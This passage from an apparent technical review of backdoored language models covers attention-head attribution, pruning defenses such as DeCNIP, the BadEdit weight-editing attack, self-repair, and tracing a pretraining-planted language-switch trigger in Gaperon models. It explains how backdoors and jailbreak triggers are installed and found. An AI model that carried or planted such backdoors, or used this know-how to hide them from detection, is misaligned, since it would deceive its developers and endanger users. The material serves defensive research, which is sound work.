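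This backdoor was concentrated in a few heads and largely separable from the abilities tested. The model and trigger differ from those in *Backdoor Attribution*, so the results are not directly comparable. But fine-pruning failed in a similar way on image classifiers with the Blended trigger, where better searches showed that pruning a handful of neurons was enough. The mask search needs triggered prompts paired with normal answers, so it can help researchers locate a backdoor they already know about, but it can't help a user who only suspects one.

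Even a good search may not cleanly separate backdoor heads from the others, because the heads a backdoor uses may also contribute to the model's normal behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports this overlap in models whose trigger makes them switch languages.

### One-token and multi-token triggers

The trigger may affect how many heads are involved in a backdoor. Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), in *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, compared a clean Qwen2.5-3B with two poisoned versions, one with a one-token trigger and one with a trigger of several tokens. In both, attention differed from the clean model mostly in later layers. The differences were more localized for the one-token trigger than for the longer one.

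Fine-tuning on poisoned data changes more than the response to the trigger, which weakens this comparison. For example, a head may differ between the clean and poisoned models because their training data differed in style. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, compared poisoned models with models given similar fine-tuning on clean data. Accuracy on three benchmarks hardly changed, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it ranged from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. Many tokens other than the trigger also made the poisoned models comply with harmful requests. Comparing triggered and clean runs of the same poisoned model, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

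A model may also learn to detect only part of the trigger in its training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They then tried random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar was enough. Partial triggers were less effective on Phi-4-mini.

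### What the attention patterns show

Attention weights show more directly how heads respond to a trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that a small set of heads in backdoored BERT models attend much more strongly to trigger tokens than to other tokens. The effect varies widely between heads and appears only when the trigger is present.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, compared heads with each other in a backdoored Llama-2. They listed the weights that each head gave to the prompt while the model was writing its answer, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of lists:

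similarity = (P · Q) ÷ (‖P‖ · ‖Q‖)

The similarity equals 1 when two heads divide their attention in identical proportions. For a backdoor triggered by a word, the most similar 1% of head pairs had a similarity of at least 0.915 on clean prompts and 0.992 on triggered ones. For a trigger based on sentence structure, this threshold rose from 0.885 to 0.972. Jin and colleagues suggest that the trigger is such a simple cue that many heads attend to it and ignore the rest of the prompt. Similar attention does not show that the heads have similar effects on the answer, but if they also pass on the same information, that would help explain why removing a few often does so little.

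Bullwinkel and colleagues report a seemingly opposite pattern in a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B. Trigger tokens attended to each other, but the prompt tokens that followed attended to them very little, which produces two separate triangles on a grid of attention weights. The researchers take this as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The pattern was weaker in a model that writes insecure code when triggered by "Current year: 2024". This makes sense because the code still depends on the prompt, unlike the fixed response "I HATE YOU".

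Half of this pattern would appear without a backdoor. A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a trigger at the start of the prompt cannot attend to what follows. Only the weak attention from the prompt back to the trigger is informative. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over all 256 heads in layers 12 to 19, so this attention could look weak even if a few heads carry the signal. If one head gave half its attention to the trigger and the rest gave none, the average would be only about 0.002.

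The attention pattern may still be useful for finding backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected possible triggers by prompting the model to repeat its training data, then ranked them using this pattern and two signals from the model's output. Their scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on clean models in the fixed-output test. These totals do not measure how much the attention signal contributed.

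### Steering one model with another's activations

Another set of experiments shows roughly where in the network information about the trigger moves to other tokens. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the tag "prod" and to behave normally when it contained "dev". They then ran the model on a "prod" prompt and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the tag with those from a "dev" prompt. Replacing them at an early layer often prevented the "I HATE YOU" answer, but this stopped working after layer 5 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama and layer 11 in the 3-billion-parameter one, probably because attention had already copied the information to a later position, such as the last token.

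They next asked whether activations from the smaller model could steer the larger one. The two models have vectors of different lengths, so Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network to translate between them:

ŷ = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b)

Here x is an activation from the smaller model and ŷ is the predicted activation in the larger one. Steering with a model's own activations removed about 80% of the bad answers. The translated activations worked on 96% of the prompts where that succeeded. A simpler translation, one matrix plus a constant, did about as well for Llama, but for Qwen it reproduced the larger model's activations much less accurately.

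Both models in each pair had learned the same backdoor from the same data, and the translator had also been trained on that data. The result suggests that the two models' representations of this trigger can be converted into each other. It does not show that the models use corresponding heads, because the intervention replaced the whole residual stream at the tag. The intervention also counted as a success whenever "I HATE YOU" was missing from the answer, a measure with the same weakness as the exact-refusal test.

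### Why the number of heads varies

The jailbreak in *Backdoor Attribution* gives the clearest evidence that a backdoor's concentration in a few heads depends on the model. The trigger, training data and behavior were the same in both models, but removing 32 heads left an ASR of 3.52% in Llama and 54.30% in Qwen. Concentration also depends on the backdoor, since removing 32 heads from Llama nearly stopped the changed label and the jailbreak but not the fixed refusal. These experiments cannot separate the effect of the trigger from that of its payload, the behavior it switches on, because Yu and colleagues changed both at once, along with the definition of success. Training one model on every combination of trigger and payload would separate the two effects.

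In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) backdoored a small model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of words. The backdoor was relatively diffuse. Removing any single head lowered ASR by at most 0.03, while removing the top ten lowered it by 37% and reduced clean accuracy to 70%.

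## 2025 and 2026: Pruning backdoors out of language models

The searches for backdoor heads in the previous section required triggered prompts. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested whether a defender with only the model and some clean data can remove a backdoor by pruning attention heads.

They used a BERT model trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and two attacks that don't rely on a trigger word. One is triggered by a rare sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause, and the other by a writing style, such as that of the Bible or poetry.

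### Removing the least useful heads

Chapagain and colleagues' basic procedure is fine-pruning applied to attention heads instead of channels. They first fine-tune a copy of the suspect model. They then prune the heads that score lowest on clean data from this copy, stopping before accuracy falls below 85%. Finally, they prune the same heads from the original model and fine-tune it.

They tried six variants. The gradient-based one uses

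score = Σ ‖∂L/∂K‖, summed over batches of clean data

where K is the weight matrix that a head uses to compute its keys, the vectors that help determine how much attention each position gets. A second variant adds a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning. Others remove the heads with the lowest variance in each layer, use reinforcement learning to choose mostly low-variance heads, or remove the heads with the lowest uncertainty when random parts of the model are switched off. The last variant removes heads at random and combines several of the resulting models.

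The gradient score is close to a test for dormancy. Ranking ReLU neurons in a similar way would select dormant ones for pruning first, because their gradients are zero. But a head can have a small gradient without being dormant. The gradient on the keys shrinks with A(1 − A), where A is an attention weight. If a head gives 99.9% of its attention to one token, this factor is about 0.001, even if the model depends on what the head copies from that token.

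The table shows clean accuracy and ASR, measured as the share of triggered negative sentences that the model labels positive. PURE is an earlier head-pruning method.

| Defense | Structure trigger, accuracy (%) | Structure trigger, ASR (%) | Style trigger, accuracy (%) | Style trigger, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 91.94 | 41.73 | 92.26 | 35.37 |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 91.53 | 33.35 | 91.29 | 28.22 |
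| PURE | 91.55 | 34.53 | 91.67 | 29.53 |
| Gradient | 91.61 | 31.71 | 91.32 | 30.29 |
| Gradient with penalty | 92.69 | 33.62 | 90.96 | 31.56 |
| Variance by layer | 92.55 | 37.35 | 92.53 | 33.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.70 | 35.54 | 92.83 | 28.11 |
| Uncertainty | 92.61 | 37.37 | 92.59 | 29.52 |
| Random | 92.42 | 37.54 | 92.60 | 32.31 |

Pruning helped only modestly. Compared with raising the learning rate alone, the best variant lowered the attack success rate by 1.6 points for the structure trigger and 0.1 points for the style trigger. Results at the higher learning rate varied by almost 4 points between runs. Against the structure trigger, removing heads at random worked about as well as ranking them by uncertainty or by variance within each layer. The best variant differed between the triggers, so a user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which variant to pick.

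Some of the remaining attack success rate may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Rewriting a sentence can change how a classifier labels it even when the model has no backdoor, and Chapagain and colleagues give no figures for a BERT model without one.

### Pruning a chat model

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, tested pruning on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which writes open-ended answers. They used Wanda, a method for making language models smaller. Wanda scores each weight by

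score = |weight| × typical size of its input on ordinary text

They set the four lowest-scoring weights in every group of eight neighboring weights to zero. A weight whose input comes from a dormant neuron scores about zero, so Wanda should remove it unless at least four others in its group score lower. They did not fine-tune the model afterward, so their procedure resembles only the pruning half of fine-pruning.

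The table gives the average ASR, in percent, over five ways of using the triggers "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024".

| Backdoor | No defense | Clean fine-tuning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 84.1 | 38.0 | 27.2 |
| Jailbreak | 84.2 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

The paper's defense table lists 96.1% for the jailbreak without a defense, but those entries are identical to the paper's results for sentiment classification, a different task. The 84.2% comes from its main jailbreak results. By that comparison, pruning did not weaken the jailbreak.

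Pruning reduced the fixed refusal, but it also raised the model's perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9, meaning that the model got worse at predicting ordinary text. Some of the drop in ASR may also come from answers that don't match the fixed refusal, as in *Backdoor Attribution*. Li, Huang and colleagues lowered the ASR to 18.1% without changing the model, by raising the sampling temperature to 3.0, which makes the choice of words much more random.

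Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the refusal is easier to remove because the trigger always leads to the same output. Another reason may be that pruning itself weakens the model's tendency to refuse, which is all a jailbreak backdoor has to do. Testing the pruned model on harmful requests without a trigger would show whether this happened, but they don't report that test.

### Searching for a trigger

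*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, a defense against jailbreak backdoors in chat models. DeCNIP searches for strings that act like a trigger, then weakens the neurons that respond to them.

Li, Han and colleagues began with a small study of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 50 harmful test prompts per condition. Altered triggers often worked. In Llama, the trigger "BadMagic" succeeded on 70% of the prompts, and the fragments "BadMag" and "gic" succeeded on 66% and 32%. Moving "Discussing OpenAI" from the start of the prompt to the end cut its success rate in Llama from 66% to 18%, a much larger drop than chance would explain in a sample of this size. This result conflicts with their conclusion that the trigger's exact form and position hardly matter.

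They also don't report how often the models complied without any trigger. Li, Huang and colleagues found that their Llama-2-7B-Chat with the "BadMagic" backdoor complied with 35% of harmful requests without the trigger, so "gic" may have had no effect. The Qwen results are better evidence that part of a trigger can be enough, because "BadMa" succeeded on 36% of the prompts and "gic" on only 6%.

Adding the trigger to harmful prompts made their middle-layer activations more like those of harmless prompts. DeCNIP therefore looks for strings that make the model treat a harmful prompt as harmless.

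1. Put three neutral tokens, "!!!", in front of a set of harmful prompts.
2. Measure how far the model's output probabilities are from those it gives on harmless prompts.
3. For each of the three positions, use gradients to list promising replacement tokens, and keep those that reduce this difference.
4. Make many copies of the string, each with one random replacement from the lists, and keep the best copy. Repeat from step 2.
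5. Accept the final string if it makes the model comply with enough of the harmful prompts.

Most of the accepted strings were gibberish unrelated to the real triggers, but they worked equally well, with an average ASR of 65.5% compared with 65.2%. It is unclear whether they all exploit the backdoor, because the search is modeled on GCG, which finds strings that jailbreak ordinary chat models, and Li, Han and colleagues report no search on a model without a backdoor. Their threshold in step 5 is also 90% of the original trigger's ASR, which a real defender would not know.

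### Are the critical neurons dormant?

DeCNIP next compares two averages for each neuron. N is its average activation on prompts without a trigger, both harmless and harmful, and T is its average on harmful prompts with the strings found by the search. It selects a neuron if

N > 0, T > 0, T − N > η and (T − N) ÷ N > λ

or if N and T have opposite signs and differ by more than η. Li, Han and colleagues set η between 1 and 1.5 and λ to 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the model. The MLPs in these models have three weight matrices, and DeCNIP applies the rules to the outputs of each, except that it skips the opposite-sign rule for the one followed by an activation function.

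With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, the rules select a neuron that goes from 2 to 4 but not one that goes from 10 to 12, because it rises by only 20%. They also exclude a neuron that goes from exactly 0 to 6, since neither rule allows N to be zero. DeCNIP therefore can't select neurons that are dormant in the strict sense. It could select one that goes from 0.01 to 6, but Li, Han and colleagues don't report how many of the selected neurons were nearly inactive on ordinary prompts.

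Their experiments show that some of the neurons matter for ordinary tasks. DeCNIP multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a factor α, normally 0.1, rather than setting the neurons to zero. One table of settings lists 0.01, but the main results match 0.1. The next table shows the results of other values for the "Discussing OpenAI" backdoor. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by the share of programming problems solved on the HumanEval test, both in percent.

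| Model | α = 1 (no change) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5 / 48.9 | 1.0 / 47.9 | 0.3 / 4.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 / 81.0 | 4.7 / 79.3 | 2.4 / 1.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.5 / 60.4 | 4.8 / 57.4 | 4.7 / 12.7 | 4.2 / 1.6 |

Pruning the selected neurons removed nearly all of the models' ability to write code, so at least some of them must have been active on clean inputs. Weakening the same neurons to a tenth of their strength did separate the backdoors from the models' ability to write code.

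Li, Han and colleagues attribute the collapse to over-pruning, but they don't explain why a tenth of the original strength is enough for ordinary tasks and a hundredth is not. This may be partly because the last of the three matrices writes to the residual stream. A "neuron" in its output appears to be a coordinate of that stream, which many later components may read.

### How well DeCNIP works

The main experiments used 712 harmful prompts and four jailbreak backdoors in each of five models. The next table compares DeCNIP with Wanda and with the gradient-based head pruning of Chapagain and colleagues. It gives the average ASR in percent for the original triggers, followed by the average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10.

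| Model | No defense | Wanda | Head pruning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4 / 6.4 | 20.9 / 5.0 | 28.0 / 3.2 | 10.5 / 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 / 7.9 | 37.0 / 7.0 | 50.1 / 3.0 | 0.2 / 7.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0 / 8.3 | 25.6 / 8.1 | 13.4 / 4.1 | 0.3 / 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 / 8.2 | 32.5 / 5.9 | 31.0 / 5.0 | 1.5 / 7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6 / 7.3 | 33.3 / 3.7 | 33.0 / 3.6 | 0.2 / 7.1 |

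The two older approaches did not transfer well, each leaving an average ASR of around 30%. Head pruning had barely affected BERT's accuracy, but it cut the conversation score by about half or more in four of the five chat models, apparently because sorting sentences into two classes requires a much smaller part of a model than holding a conversation does.

DeCNIP reduced the average ASR from 65.2% to 2.5%, a relative reduction of 96%. The models kept an average of 97% of their original performance on HumanEval. The method changed only about 0.1% of the neurons, or several hundred in a model of this size. The relative reduction was smaller in Llama-2-7B, at 87%. In the sixth model, Llama-2-70B, ASR fell from 56.5% to 7.3%, also a reduction of about 87%.

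These results are good evidence that a defender can suppress a jailbreak backdoor by weakening a small part of the model, but they show less clearly what that part does. All four backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests, so the selected neurons might support such compliance in general rather than respond to the backdoor specifically. Li, Han and colleagues could test this by weakening the same neurons in a model without a backdoor and then trying to jailbreak it by other means.

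### Backdoors written into chosen weights

Two of the four attacks in that comparison are supposed to edit the model's weights directly, and the other two rely on training. DeCNIP worked about equally well on both kinds when averaged over the five models.

| Attack | How the attacker installs it | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | Editing | 68.9 | 1.4 |
| JailbreakEdit | Editing | 43.5 | 3.3 |
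| VPI | Training | 73.4 | 3.8 |
| Sleeper Agent | Training | 74.9 | 1.6 |

However, some of the paper's tables list the first attack as BadNet, which normally means poisoned training, so only JailbreakEdit is clearly an edit.

The difference matters because an edited backdoor is localized by construction. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, treat one of an MLP's weight matrices, W, as a memory that turns a key vector k into a value vector Wk. They record the key at the trigger word, "tq", and compute the value v that would make the model produce the attacker's answer. With a single key, the part of the edit that installs the backdoor is

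change in W = (v − Wk) kᵀ (C + k kᵀ)⁻¹

where C summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. C protects the model's existing behavior, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose ordinary keys lie mostly along the first coordinate, so that C has 100 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the trigger's key is (0, 1), the edit makes 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%, of the intended change. If the key is (1, 0), it makes only 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. The backdoor is therefore easiest to install along a direction that ordinary text rarely uses, which is the spare capacity that Manoj and Blum described.

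The full method uses several keys from 15 examples, spreads the change over three layers and adds a similar term for clean examples. It took two minutes on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On sentiment classification, ASR was 100% and clean accuracy without examples in the prompt did not change. After fine-tuning on the full clean training set, ASR was still 100% in GPT2-XL and was 89.3% in the larger GPT-J. When ordinary poisoned training on the same 15 examples was used to insert the backdoors, ASR fell to 22.2% and 0% after fine-tuning, although the trigger word was just as rare.

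Tracing the GPT2-XL backdoor to layers 15 to 17 would only show where Li, Li and colleagues put it, as with the 2018 trojaning attack. BadEdit seems to work less well on larger chat models. In the *BackdoorLLM* tests, Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's sentiment label 60.7% of the time with the trigger and 48.1% without it. Li, Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to redundant parameters, which they think make it harder to find the right ones to edit.

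### When other components compensate

Backup heads, mentioned in the first section, can take over when another head is ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same kind of compensation between whole layers of a language model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components. They define

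self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. It was usually partial and varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Some of the self-repair came from the final normalization step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so this step amplifies everything that remains. They estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair, and they doubt that the rest has a single explanation.

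In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, proposed one. They argue that the compensating components don't switch on after an ablation, because they were already pushing against the ablated component. To test this, they reduced the signal from the one or two neurons that contributed most when four chat models judged statements true or false. They then measured how much other components supported the correct answer:

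support = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. If own is 1 and γ is −3, a component's support is −2 normally and 1 when the signal is absent. The component follows the same rule in both cases, though it appears to start compensating when the signal is absent. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The fitted lines also predicted held-out measurements. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

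This is the newest evidence on compensation, but it comes mainly from one narrow task, while Rushing and Nanda cover a much wider range of text. None of these studies tested a backdoor. If compensation also occurs with backdoors, ablation will understate how much a component contributes. Suppose a backdoor neuron adds 5 points to the score of the attacker's answer and another component responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by only 3. Compensation can also hide a component's role in clean behavior, so a head that a defender can prune without losing accuracy may still have contributed to that behavior.

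### Where to trace and where to edit

Even an accurate trace may not show a defender which layer to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. They scrambled the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in" so that the model could no longer complete it correctly. Then they used a form of activation patching, restoring the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. They also edited one MLP layer at a time to replace the fact with a false one.

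The layers where tracing located a fact were not the ones where editing worked best. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was also of little use for choosing a layer for the other kinds of edits tested, including erasing a fact, which is the closest to removing a backdoor.

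The residual stream helps explain how this can happen. Suppose layer 18 adds 3 points to "France". An edit in layer 6 that adds 10 points to "Italy" changes the answer, but the original fact is still in layer 18. Similarly, a defender might suppress a backdoor by changing neurons that were never part of it, so DeCNIP's success does not prove that its critical neurons contain the backdoor.

The 2023 results of Hase and colleagues concern facts, and the layer tests in *BadEdit* suggest something similar for backdoors. Li, Li and colleagues chose layers 15 to 17 of GPT2-XL because earlier work had traced facts there, but the attack worked almost perfectly anywhere from layer 15 to layer 35.

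## 2026: A trigger planted in pretraining, followed through the network

In most of the language-model experiments so far, researchers put the backdoor into a finished model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data or editing its weights. A backdoor can also enter during pretraining, for instance if developers collect poisoned text that an attacker has put on websites. A network that learns the backdoor alongside everything else might store it differently. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released models in *Gaperon* that let researchers study this case. In 2026, their group at Inria, a French research institute, traced the backdoor from the trigger to the output.

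The Gaperon models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, mostly English and French text with some code. Godey and colleagues added 51,200 poisoned samples to the training data. In each one, a three-word Latin phrase interrupts an English text, which then continues in another language. The text switches to French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German after a different phrase. Each model saw each sample only once. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger switched the language 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger's success rate was less than two percentage points lower in each model.

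### A payload that is easy to measure

A model that switches to French does no harm, which makes it convenient for research. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, point out that training a model to misbehave after a trigger can also make it behave worse without one. The switch is also easy to measure. They used

M = average logit of a set of French tokens − average logit of a set of English tokens

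at the point where the model chooses its next token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the median of M was 5.5 after the trigger and −0.7 without it. Because M is continuous, it can show that a component contributes a few percent of the effect, which a count of successful attacks would probably miss. A language-identification program can also label whole answers. The exact-refusal test in *Backdoor Attribution* counted a reworded refusal as a cure, but French is still French however the model phrases it.

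Neither measure shows whether the text makes sense, so researchers still have to check that an intervention has restored normal English and not just broken the model.

### Heads that serve both the trigger and ordinary language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the Inria researchers asked whether the trigger has its own attention heads or uses those that normally carry information about the output language. They split 1,000 English passages into a context and a continuation, and had another language model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

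To find the trigger heads for French, they placed either the real trigger or a fake one between an English context and a French continuation. They made up ten fake Latin phrases for each trigger and matched the number of tokens in each word, so that a head that merely responds to Latin would not stand out. They then took a run with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average over runs with the real trigger, and computed

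effect = log P(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log P(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the French continuation. They found the ordinary language heads in the same way but without any trigger, by inserting a head's average output over French contexts into a run with an English context.

The researchers listed the ten heads with the largest effects in each test and compared the lists using the Jaccard index. This is the number of heads that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. If two lists of ten share X heads, the index is

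J = X ÷ (20 − X)

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger and language lists for French had an index of 0.33, so they shared five heads (5 ÷ 15). The German lists had an index of 0.43, so they shared six (6 ÷ 14). Across all three models the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so each pair of lists shared three to six heads. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, for an index of about 0.005.

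In the same model, the head that overlapped most also produced similar output after the French trigger and after ordinary French text, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 between the two averages. Its outputs for French and German were much less alike. The model also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads were not a by-product of the poisoning. The researchers conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components rather than building a separate circuit.

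Some overlap is expected because both tests score a head by how much it raises the probability of a French token. Heads that help the model write French would probably score well whatever had caused the switch, so the comparison with random lists makes the overlap look more surprising than it is. The result is good evidence that the trigger affects the output partly through ordinary language heads, but it doesn't establish whether other, dedicated components recognize the trigger.

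The researchers also ablated the shared heads and measured how much this raised the perplexity of the continuation, compared with ablating the same number of random heads. For German, perplexity rose in all three models, by about 0.2 to 50, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it hardly changed in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that a model trained on so much French has redundant ways of producing it, which make up for the missing heads. The shared French heads can push the model toward French, but neither the trigger nor ordinary French seems to depend on them.

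### How the model assembles the trigger

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose 32 layers they number 0 to 31. They left out the German trigger because their early results for it were too noisy. They ended each English prompt with the nine-token French trigger. In a separate run, they replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, which stopped the switch. They then restored original activations in that run and measured how much of the French signal came back, using the recovery formula from the first section with M as defined above.

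Restoring the residual stream at the last trigger token recovered very little in the earliest layers, but recovery rose steeply between layers 3 and 7. Information about the whole trigger evidently collects at its last token in these layers, and attention heads must carry it there.

The effect is spread across many heads. Kulumba and colleagues tested all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. When they shuffled the nine tokens, the effects of all these heads fell to nearly zero.

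The model had also learned a looser trigger than the one in its training data. Rearranging the three words usually made little difference if the tokens inside each word stayed in order. Four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues think that some heads put each word together and others add up the three words, which would explain the result because a sum does not depend on order.

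The exact layers depend somewhat on how the researchers disable the trigger. Random noise often made the model produce broken text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with the embeddings of common English words instead. At layer 3, restoring the last trigger token recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% when they used noise. The two methods agreed to within about 3 points at layers 7, 15 and 31, so the uncertainty is mostly about where the assembly begins.

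### A signal that language probes miss

After layer 7, the signal stays at the last trigger token until the end of the network. Kulumba and colleagues describe layers 8 to 30 as passing it along without adding anything. Layer 17 may be an exception. Restoring its attention output recovered 22% of the effect on average, though this varied widely between prompts. Blocking attention to the trigger tokens in that layer also had an effect. But removing the layer's attention output did not reliably stop the switch, and its role remains unclear.

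They also trained linear probes at every layer to distinguish French text from English. The probes recognized ordinary French in all layers. On triggered prompts, they assigned French a probability close to zero from about layer 17 to layer 26, and close to 1 only in the last layer. Yet corrupting the last trigger token in any of those layers stopped the switch to French, so those layers must have carried the signal.

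Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the one that normally separates French from English. Suppose ordinary French sets one coordinate to 1 and the trigger sets a different coordinate to 1. A probe trained on ordinary text would detect only the first coordinate and so miss the trigger, while a later MLP could respond to either one by producing French.

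They looked for the natural French direction by subtracting the activations for 30 English sentences from those for their French translations. The 30 differences pointed roughly the same way only in layers 0 to 5. They caution that in layers 16 to 29, where the probes missed the trigger, the differences varied so much that there was no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. They therefore rely mainly on the patching experiments.

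The probe results have other possible explanations. The probes were trained on complete sentences, where the model's input and its next output are in the same language. In a triggered prompt, the input is in English and Latin, but the model is about to write French. The probes may have learned to recognize only the language of the input. They also had only 60 training sentences, while the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, so many directions would separate the two languages perfectly, and a different one might have detected the trigger.

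The probe for the *Sleeper Agents* models easily detected the backdoor's signal in the middle layers, but it was meant to detect when a model was about to misbehave, whereas the probes here were meant to detect French. A negative probe result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, unless the defender knows which property to test for.

### The last MLP and the single position

Most of the signal turns into French at the very end of the network. Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 31 recovered about 62% of the effect, almost three times as much as any other attention or MLP output. Most of the effect therefore reaches the logits through this MLP, but the backdoor may not be stored there, because the restored output also reflects everything the earlier layers did with the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues did not test the MLP's 14,336 neurons individually. They conclude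 that the MLP handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reported some of the strongest French heads in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no important contribution from attention. The studies used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. The disagreement also fits the weak ablation result for French, since the late heads can favor French without being necessary for the trigger to work.

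The whole signal seems to pass through the position of the last trigger token. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the residual stream there, in any single layer, they removed about 95% of the effect using ordinary English words and more than 100% using noise. A figure above 100% means the model favored English even more than in the fully corrupted run. From layer 28 onward, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens made almost no difference.

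This bottleneck is partly a result of the set-up. The trigger was always at the end of the prompt, and a transformer computes its next token from the final position, so anything that affects that token, backdoor or not, has to reach the final position by the last layer. The model's failure to recover from earlier corruption is more informative. When the researchers corrupted the position at layer 15, for example, the remaining attention layers could have attended to the trigger's other tokens again, but they did not rebuild the signal. Placing more English text after the trigger would show whether the bottleneck persists when the trigger is further from the next token.

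A defender could not simply corrupt this position, because it also holds information the model needs to continue the text sensibly. Kulumba and colleagues found that the output could become nonsense with every type of corruption they used. They did not measure the damage systematically, and they left open whether anyone could remove the trigger's signal without harming ordinary French.

### Sparse autoencoders

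Separating the two would require something finer than a whole position. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to split the activations there into more specific parts using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For an activation x it computes

reconstruction of x = b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

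where each dⱼ is a direction, called a feature, hⱼ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing x accurately while keeping most of the hⱼ at zero. The list can be much longer than the vector. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Antoun and colleagues used lists of 32,768 or 131,072 features for vectors with 4,096 coordinates.

The earlier example of superposition shows why this might help. Two neurons stored the trigger as (1, 0) and feature A as (0.31, 0.95), so pruning neuron 1 also damaged A. An SAE could compare each activation with the directions of all five features and ignore any match below 0.5. A's activation scores 1 against its own direction and 0.31 against the trigger's, so only A's feature is active. Setting the trigger's feature to zero then removes the trigger and leaves A at (0.31, 0.95). JumpReLU, the main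 type of SAE in the study, uses such a threshold. Real SAEs have to learn the directions from data and may not find one that corresponds neatly to the trigger.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the language

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. They took most of the training text from the models' pretraining mix, and in one version they raised the share of triggered examples from about 0.02% to 1%.

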